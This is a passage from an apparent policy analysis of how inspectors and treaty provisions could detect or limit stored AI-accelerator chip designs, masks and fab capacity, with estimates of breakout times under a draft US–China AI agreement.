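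Financial rewards might also encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30 percent of the resulting penalties, according to Wasil and colleagues. In one case, three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement. Scher and colleagues warn that some governments may see such rewards as paying citizens to betray their country.

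A determined government could prevent its engineers from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews. The draft treaty would let the engineer's own government oversee an interview to prevent misconduct. This might protect the engineer from foreign pressure, but few people would reveal a state secret with an official listening. Some accusations would also be mistaken or malicious, so inspectors would want documents or physical evidence to support any they heard.

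#### Purchase and licence records

Software vendors' records can show who obtained design tools, as a recent criminal case demonstrates. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold design hardware, software and circuit designs to a customer called the Central South CAD Center. This was an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, which the US put on its Entity List in 2015 because of its supercomputer work. The sales totaled more than $45 million between 2015 and 2020, and Cadence also lent the customer emulation hardware. The subsidiary admitted concealing the customer's identity.

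DLA Piper counts 56 unlicensed exports, while the Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025) counts at least 59. Cadence ended the relationship in September 2020. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140.6 million in penalties and forfeiture. The total includes part of a $95 million penalty that the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025).

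The case is encouraging because investigators reconstructed individual sales to a disguised buyer. But the sales continued for about five years, and the plea came almost five years after they ended. Inspectors also cannot tell from sales records what a customer designed. The same programs are used to design phone processors and forbidden accelerators, so inspectors would learn only that a site could design accelerators, not whether it had.

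A licence key is more specific than an invoice because it specifies the product version and the computer that controls access. If a site kept renewing tools for an old process but had no product on that process, inspectors would have good reason to ask why. The site might be renewing them because a customer still needed repairs to a chip it had bought years earlier. Inspectors would also need help from the vendor's government, and they would learn little from licence keys about a country that relied on its own design software.

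Wasil and colleagues also propose tracking customs data and large payments, mainly to find AI hardware. Customs officers might notice an imported emulator, but they would not detect downloaded software.

#### Process data

Inspectors could learn more from a fab's dealings with its customers than from a vendor's sales. An engineer who keeps a layout up to date has to ask the fab for its current design rules and transistor models. Inspectors who saw these requests would know which process the engineer was working on and roughly when.

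Every other customer of the fab also requests new process data, so a request looks suspicious only if inspectors know what the chip is. The die size and the presence of an HBM interface would be useful clues. Records of these requests could also reassure other governments. If a fab had revised its process several times and nobody had requested the new data for an old accelerator, the stored layout would probably be getting harder to use. This evidence would be weaker where one company owned both the design team and the fab, since the two might share data informally.

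#### Verification computers

Emulators are large, expensive and made by few companies, so inspectors could plausibly count them. Usage logs would show the months of continuous emulation that a flagship AI chip needs. The draft treaty's rules on computer clusters would probably not cover these machines, because the rules apply to AI chips.

A long emulation job shows that engineers are testing a large chip design, but large graphics and network chips need long jobs too. To tell whether the chip is an AI accelerator, inspectors would have to examine the design or ask the company which product it was for. Long jobs can reveal a new accelerator but not one that is already finished, because a frozen layout needs no further emulation.

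#### Test chips, mask orders and packaging trials

Manufacturing is the easiest stage to monitor because it happens in few buildings and uses objects that inspectors can count. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin physical checks of fabs within a year, using cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews. They base this judgement on earlier research and discussions with experts, not on a trial.

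Fabs routinely make small test chips to measure a new process, and suppliers of circuit blocks make them to prove that a memory interface works, so a small test chip is poor evidence of a reserve. A pilot batch of complete accelerators is much better evidence, and the chips themselves could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. On the earlier estimate of 32 usable dies per wafer, a single wafer could supply twice that number, if each chip matched an H100 and the state had HBM for them.

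Mask orders come earlier and are harder to explain away. A leading-edge mask set is so expensive that few organisations would order one without planning to use it. The order alone might show only the process and the number of layers, which could be the same for a permitted chip. The mask data would show which kind of chip it was, because they contain the shapes that the fab will print. Engineers could check them for large arrays of matrix units and for memory interfaces along the edge of the die. If a state already had masks in storage, inspectors would need to find them or catch the fab using them.

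Packaging trials are the last sign inspectors could find before accelerators are finished. Monitoring under the draft treaty already covers HBM production and packaging, so inspectors could compare the number of HBM stacks delivered with the number in declared products. A mismatch might point to hidden accelerators, but it might also come from stacks that failed during assembly, so the packaging company would have to account for its scrap.

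The earlier inspectors detect manufacturing, the more warning other governments get. Under the illustrative timings used earlier, detecting the mask order would give six months' warning of the first accelerators, detecting the start of wafer processing would give four months, and detecting packaging would give one. Governments would have more time in each case before accelerators were produced in large quantities.

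A state that planned to start manufacturing only after it withdrew would produce none of these signs beforehand. Monitoring the fabs would still make its stored designs less useful, because it could not secretly make and test a new accelerator chip.

### How trade secrecy limits access

The evidence most informative to inspectors is also what chip companies most want to protect. A layout shows competitors how the chip works, and a fab's rules and transistor models reveal much about its manufacturing process. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a general trade-off between transparency and security, since even basic facts about location or computing capacity could expose other sensitive information.

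This problem is especially serious for layouts, because an inspector who took a copy home could give another state part of the kind of reserve that inspections are meant to limit. That state would still need a compatible fab to make chips from the layout, but its engineers could learn from the design even without one.

The draft treaty does not fully resolve how to keep chip designs confidential during inspections. Inspectors on a short-notice visit, known as a challenge inspection, would have to protect sensitive information and report only what was relevant to the agreement. But the treaty's technical body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Chip companies in either country might reasonably fear that their designs would reach the other country's government.

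The host of a challenge inspection would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council had voted unanimously for the inspection. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own companies.

Nuclear inspections offer some reason for optimism. Baker finds that states accepted them even though concerns about commercial secrets and national competitiveness influenced the negotiations. Nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. These precedents are less helpful for chip designs because revealing a layout would hand a rival much of the design work, while revealing a plant's location does not show how to build one.

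Several arrangements could limit what inspectors learn. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors limited access, so that they could confirm a data centre was not running a forbidden training job but would not see exactly what it was doing. Scher and Thiergart propose that a small group of experts from each country review chip designs under strict security. A chip company might prefer this to a general inspection, but it would still have to trust every member of the group.

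Inspectors might be able to check a layout without seeing it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes *confidential computing*, in which two parties agree on a program, run it on private data and see only the result. The board discusses this for testing AI models, but a similar program could examine a layout and report its process, estimated performance and number of memory interfaces. The board warns that current chips probably cannot protect such a computation against every attack by a state. It suggests that the parties could jointly build and guard a neutral data centre for the most sensitive work.

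Even a perfectly secure program could examine only the file that a company gave it. For a chip in production, inspectors could compare the file with samples from the fab. An unmanufactured design has no chip to compare it with, so inspectors would have to rely on design records and interviews.

### What a clean search would prove

Limits on access matter because a search that finds nothing is weak evidence unless the search was thorough. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival has a reserve, and inspectors find nothing in a search that would detect an existing reserve 20 percent of the time. The government should then still put the chance of a reserve at about 44 percent.

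In 100 such cases, the rival would have a reserve in 50, and inspectors would find 10 of those reserves and miss 40. There would be no reserve in the other 50, so inspectors would find nothing in 90 cases altogether. The rival would have a reserve in 40 of those 90, or about 44 percent, so finding nothing would barely lower the government's estimate from 50 percent. If inspectors could find 80 percent of reserves, they would miss only 10, and the chance of a reserve after they found nothing would fall to 10 in 60, or about 17 percent.

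More generally, let *p* be the chance of a reserve before the search and *d* the chance that inspectors would find it if it existed. If they never mistake lawful work for a reserve, the chance after a clean search is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

The table also includes a search that finds 90 percent of reserves. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites this figure as the IAEA's approximate target for detecting significant diversions of nuclear material. The IAEA can measure that material, so its target is a useful comparison but does not predict what chip inspectors could achieve.

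| Chance that the search finds an existing reserve | Belief after a clean search, starting from 50% | Belief after a clean search, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 88% |
| 80% | 17% | 64% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |

The 90 percent starting probability might be reasonable for a country with a large chip industry if the question were only whether it had a usable accelerator layout. A government that started there would remain unsure even if an excellent search found nothing. Finding no recent mask orders at a monitored fab could be far more convincing, because inspectors would be more likely to detect such orders and would have less reason to expect them in the first place.

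Repeating a weak search helps only if the searches are independent. Seven independent searches that each found 20 percent of reserves would together find nearly 80 percent. In practice, the searches would probably miss the same things. For example, seven visits to the same declared office would not reveal work done elsewhere. Wasil and colleagues recommend combining methods so that one can cover another's weaknesses. For chip designs, staff interviews, licence records and fab inspections would be a sensible combination.

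False alarms limit what inspectors can conclude from a positive result. Suppose that long emulation jobs occur in 80 percent of countries with a reserve and 40 percent of those without one. An inspector who thought a country was 50 percent likely to have a reserve would raise that estimate only to about 67 percent after seeing such a job. If a document describing plans for breakout turned up in 80 percent of countries with a reserve and 5 percent of those without, finding one would raise the same 50 percent estimate to about 94 percent. These rates are invented, but they show why inspectors should prefer evidence that lawful work rarely produces.

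The problem gets worse when inspectors check many projects. Suppose a country has 1,000 chip projects, 10 of which support a reserve, and a monitoring system flags 90 percent of those 10 and 5 percent of the rest. It would flag about 9 reserve projects and 50 lawful ones, so only about 15 percent of the flags would be correct. The draft treaty would normally allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in one country, which is too few to visit all 59 flagged projects. Inspectors would first need an easier way to clear most of them, such as asking each company which permitted product the work was for and checking the answer against the company's orders.

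## Whether a treaty can limit stored designs and tools

Inspectors can ask a company to explain an old accelerator design only if the treaty gives them grounds to, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives them few. It would restrict work on better chips and monitor production, but neither its articles nor its commentary requires parties to declare, surrender or destroy the designs, masks and design software they already have. Keeping them would therefore not be a breach. Negotiators could add such a requirement, but limiting factories would probably delay breakout more than limiting design files and software.

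### What the draft treaty covers

The broadest duty, in Article I, bars activities that "materially advance toward ASI [artificial superintelligence] as described in this Agreement". A government could argue that a rival does this by maintaining a forbidden accelerator. But "as described in this Agreement" refers to the detailed articles, and none of them mentions stored designs.

Article VI requires monitoring of production from fabrication onward. Masks might be covered as chip manufacturing equipment, which the draft defines as equipment used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips, with the full list left to an annex. Design software does not fit that definition. The draft also requires the United States and China to agree to every sale or transfer of such equipment, even within one country. If masks counted as equipment, either government could block a fab's order for a routine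 replacement, so a separate category for masks would work better.

Article VIII restricts the "design of more performant or more efficient AI chips" but does not specify a baseline for comparison. If the baseline is the world's best chip, a company could freely lay out a slower accelerator for a domestic fab. The article also lets a Research Controls division decide whether each restricted activity is prohibited or merely controlled, although the commentary describes this kind of design work as banned. Controlled work could continue under supervision, so a party might lawfully finish a better design and then store it.

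The table gives a likely reading of the draft for several things a state might do.

| Action | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Keeping the files of an accelerator already on sale | No breach |
| Renewing design software licences | No breach, unless the tools support prohibited research |
| Repairing an old layout after a change in design rules | Probably no breach |
| Moving an old accelerator to a denser process | Probably restricted, because the chip would become more efficient |
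| Designing a faster accelerator | Restricted, and a breach if the division prohibits it |
| Storing masks | No breach, unless an annex covers them |
| Making accelerators at an unmonitored fab | Breach |

The head of the technical body can widen the boundaries of restricted research for 30 days if waiting would pose a security risk. But storing a file is not research, so a duty covering existing designs would probably need an amendment. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect once the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, agree.

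Article XV requires a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice. During that time it must let other members remove or disable its large chip clusters and "ASI-enabling assets", such as advanced manufacturing equipment. A state that complied would have no fab for its stored layouts, but a state planning breakout would be unlikely to comply and could use the notice period to prepare. If its engineers needed 18 months to lay out an ordinary accelerator for a domestic fab, they could do two-thirds of the work before the withdrawal took effect. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about treaties with a fixed end date, since developers who expected no renewal could spend the remaining time preparing.

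Another proposal would do even less about designs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would restrict exports of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with international safeguards. The restrictions would not affect a state that could make its own chips from stored designs.

### Seven possible limits

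A treaty could go further than these proposals in several ways. The limits in the table differ most in how much inspectors could check.

| Limit | What inspectors could check | Main cost to lawful chipmakers |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new design work | Mask orders, but little before that | Delays to permitted chips |
| Declaration of designs | Whether listed designs match chips and masks | Disclosure of product plans |
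| Storage or destruction of masks | Serial numbers, seals and destruction records | New masks if orders resume |
| Expiring tool licences | Vendors' licence-key records | Dependence on a foreign government |
| Control of process data | Fabs' records of what they release | Paperwork and delays for each project |
| Retirement of the matching process | Machines and production lines | Lost capacity for phone and network chips |
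| Caps on fab, memory or packaging capacity | Machines, wafers, HBM stacks and packages | Fewer permitted accelerators |

#### A ban on new design work

A treaty could close the gap in Article VIII by forbidding anyone to lay out a new chip above a chosen performance score, even if better chips already existed. Governments have some experience restricting private technical work. Scher and colleagues cite the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets agencies bar inventors from publishing or even using their inventions.

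The ban would come too late to affect countries whose fabs can already make a pre-treaty accelerator. It would mainly affect countries whose companies have the logic code for an accelerator but a layout that fits only a foreign fab. Converting such a layout for another fab takes roughly 5–8 months, and inspectors would have little chance of noticing such a small project before someone ordered masks.

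A blanket ban could also obstruct the treaty's own monitoring. The draft anticipates tamper-resistant chips that inspectors could monitor remotely, and engineers would have to design them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the best versions would take two to five years to develop. The parties could exempt these projects and let inspectors review them. Each exempt project would keep a team of accelerator designers in practice, although work on permitted graphics chips would have much the same effect.

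#### Declaration of designs

Under a declaration rule, companies could keep their designs but would have to list them, along with the manufacturing process each one is meant for and the location of any masks. They would not need to hand over the layouts. They could instead give inspectors a cryptographic checksum of each file, which inspectors could later use to confirm that the company had not substituted another file.

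Arms control agreements have often started with inventories. Parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty listed their largest warships and the tonnage of each, and under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged data on weapon locations. A dishonest government could leave a chip design off such a list much more easily than a battleship.

Even so, under a declaration rule, failing to declare a design would itself be a breach, so nobody would have to prove why the government had kept it. An engineer who reported the omission would be disclosing a treaty violation, so the draft's whistleblower protections would apply. Honest declarations would also help inspectors clear lawful projects that had triggered a false alarm. The lists would show which countries were closest to breakout and might tempt others to catch up, but governments would probably suspect which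 countries those were anyway.

#### Storage or destruction of masks

The draft's rules for AI chips could serve as a model for masks. Parties would have to register their large chip clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. Even a broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction. Inspectors could number every accelerator mask set, seal those without current orders and certify the destruction of any that the parties agreed to eliminate. Fabs would keep the masks for chips they were still allowed to make.

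Under the earlier assumptions, destroying a mask set would delay breakout by only about two months, because the state could make another from the layout file. That is a small gain for destroying plates that may have cost $40 million. The US government might also have to compensate the owners, as it would if it took their chips by eminent domain.

Controlling masks would be more worthwhile if new chips contained locks. Scher and colleagues mention locks that would disable a chip unless several parties kept approving its use, though their draft does not require them. Such locks could make seized chips useless to a withdrawing state, but the state could still use its old masks to print accelerators without locks. If inspectors had destroyed those masks, the state would need new ones before it could start production.

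#### Expiring tool licences

Vendors could stop selling perpetual licences for advanced design software and refuse new keys to any state that withdrew. This would do little to delay the first chips. With yearly keys and evenly spread renewal dates, only about 8 percent of keys would expire during the month it would take the state to check a stored layout and release it to the fab. Half would expire within six months, by which time engineers might need the software to correct faults or improve yield. The state might also find a way to run the software without valid keys.

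China would have a more basic objection. Two of the three main vendors are American, so the rule would restrain China far more than the United States. The parties could let an international body decide on renewals, but the vendors would still have to obey US law. The rule would also give China another reason to develop its own tools. Expiring licences therefore seem not worth adopting, since they would cause a serious political dispute and gain little time.

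#### Control of process data

A fab could give designers updated design rules and transistor models only for permitted projects, and record each release. An old accelerator layout would then become harder to use whenever the fab changed its manufacturing process. Phone and network chips need the same data, so the restriction would have to apply to individual projects. This would be hard to enforce where one company owned both the design team and the fab.

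Article VIII could unintentionally slow the ageing of stored designs. It restricts advances in making AI-relevant chips, and old layouts would suit a manufacturing process for longer if the process stopped advancing. Fabs would still make small changes to raise yield or replace worn-out machines, so some ageing would continue. The release records would probably be more useful for showing who was maintaining a design than for stopping them.

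#### Retirement of the matching process

Retiring the manufacturing process would be a much stronger measure. If the state needed four years to restore the process, a layout drawn for it would save no time.

Inspectors could watch the fab remove or convert its machines. Article VI already has the technical body oversee this when a monitored plant closes or changes use, but monitoring ends once the work is done satisfactorily. That would be risky if the fab could convert the line back within a year. A chip treaty could allow inspections to continue after conversion, as the INF Treaty did. That 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles allowed 13 years of inspections at former production sites.

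The harm to lawful chipmaking would be great. Scher and colleagues write that most AI chips use versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process and that some of the same processes make smartphone chips. Any replacement process good enough for advanced phones could probably make accelerators too, though the accelerator design would need a new layout. If a fab could switch its new line to accelerators in 3 months but engineers needed 5–8 months to convert the design, breakout would take 17–20 months instead of 15. A respin could add 6–12 months.

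The parties could reduce the cost by retiring each process as its commercial customers left, though the old layouts would then remain usable longer. They would also need the cooperation of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear plants, even though Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

#### Caps on fab, memory or packaging capacity

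Article VI would let the Executive Council cap yearly production of AI chips to prevent rapid breakout. But a cap on output does not necessarily limit capacity. A fab could make a few accelerators and many phone processors while keeping enough equipment to switch quickly to making mostly accelerators. A cap designed to slow breakout should therefore limit how many accelerators a state could make in a month if it tried.

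Suppose a state wants *N* accelerators, already has parts for *S* of them, and can make *C* a month with its scarcest input. At full output, it needs about

(*N* − *S*) / *C* months.

In the earlier example, a state with no stockpile that made 5,000 accelerators a month needed 20 months to make 100,000. If it had already stored parts for 50,000, it would need only 10 months. The treaty would therefore have to limit stockpiles as well as factories.

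A cap on HBM would work better than a cap on fab capacity, because phone processors do not need HBM. If each accelerator used eight stacks, a memory industry that could make 40,000 stacks a month could supply 5,000 accelerators a month. A state might avoid this limit by storing a design that used slower memory, as Huawei's Ascend 950PR does. The parties could respond by limiting packaging or processor wafers too, but this would affect other products more.

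Caps this low would make it hard to meet lawful demand. The draft's caps are meant to leave room for replacing ageing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If each lasted five years, replacing them would take about 4 million chips a year, or 337,000 a month. Factories with that capacity could make 100,000 accelerators in nine days, and a state with a tenth of that capacity would need about three months.

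One solution would be to let the world's stock of AI chips shrink. Another would be to divide production so that no state could make the processors, memory and packages by itself. The second would allow more lawful production, but governments that had spent heavily on domestic supply chains would probably resist it.

### Assuming that every capable state has designs

The parties could assume that any state with a suitable fab also has a finished, silicon-proven layout, instead of trying to find every design. They would then set limits on fabs and chips that gave enough warning even if the assumption were true.

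Nuclear inspectors have made a similar assumption. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's safeguards glossary on states that have not accepted an additional protocol (an agreement for wider inspections) or where the agency has not ruled out undeclared nuclear activities. The agency assumes that such a state has the facilities to turn diverted material into bomb parts, has tested the processes with dummy components, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts. Inspectors should then be able to detect a diversion in roughly the time the state would need to convert the material. The updated glossary (IAEA 2022) may use different wording.

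For chips, the equivalent would be to assume that the state already has a proven layout and perhaps a set of masks. It could then finish its first accelerators about four months after starting the wafers, so inspectors would need to visit its fab more than once a year.

#### Setting fab limits

The earlier schedule model can be used to calculate how far from ready a fab would have to be for breakout to take a given time. It allows 18 months for a new design and 12 months for masks, wafers, packaging and production ramp-up, or 10 months if the masks are already stored.

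| Target breakout time | Fab preparation needed if the state has no design | If it has a proven layout | If it also has masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | None | 3 months | 5 months |
| 24 months | None | 12 months | 14 months |
| 36 months | 24 months | 24 months | 26 months |

Suppose the parties want breakout to take at least 24 months. If they believed that nobody had a layout, they would see no need to limit fabs, because design and manufacture would take 30 months anyway. But if a state did have a layout, and a fab that could be ready in 3 months, breakout would take only 15 months. The parties could avoid this mistake by assuming that layouts exist and keeping fabs at least 12 months from readiness. If they wanted 36 months, they would have to keep fabs 24 months from readiness whether or not a state had a layout, so they would not need to know if it had one.

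Keeping every fab 12 months from readiness would end the permitted production that the draft tries to preserve, because a fab that lawfully makes accelerators is already close to readiness. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down production but decided that the longer breakout time was not clearly worth the loss. The parties could instead license a few plants with limited capacity and keep other advanced fabs further from readiness. The licensed plants would be safest in countries that could not supply their own memory or packaging.

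A treaty based on this assumption would at least be easier to enforce than one that required searching for files. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because a suitable plant is too large and complex to build secretly. Inspectors could therefore focus on known fabs and the movement of their equipment.

States without a reserve might object to being treated as if they had one. One compromise would be to follow the IAEA, which may accept longer detection times where it has ruled out undeclared nuclear activities. A chip treaty could relax its limits for a state that accepted wider inspections or had no manufacturing process for which anyone had laid out an accelerator. Negotiators should be cautious about relaxing the limits merely because a search found no designs, since it would probably miss most reserves.

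#### Choosing a target

The parties would still have to decide how much time they needed. A proposal written ahead of the US–China summit in September 2026 recommends a breakout time of at least two to three years for AI. It takes the idea from the 2015 Iran deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The longer target allows for errors in the estimate, so governments would probably still have at least a year if AI progressed faster than expected.

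This target concerns AI capabilities, not chip production. It is the time a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from permitted AI systems to dangerous ones, such as systems that could improve themselves without human help or enable biological attacks. Chips affect that time, and the proposal allows some trade-off between the number of chips and the capability of permitted models. For example, permitting a more capable model might require halving the number of chips anyone could hold.

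A treaty could not meet this target just by setting a 24-month limit for chip production, because a withdrawing state could start training on seized chips long before its fabs delivered new ones. Limits on fabs would be more effective if the treaty also kept existing chips few, locked or easy for other parties to disable.

If the state did need new chips, building a data centre to run them might add little delay. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports, citing Epoch AI, that the shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months and that one frontier facility was completed in about four months. On the earlier schedule, a state could finish either kind of facility while its fab was still ramping up production.

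The parties would also have to review their assumptions as design tools improved. If AI cut the time needed to design a new accelerator to three months, a state with no stored designs could complete a layout while it prepared its fab for production. The assumption that every capable state has a design would then be nearly accurate.
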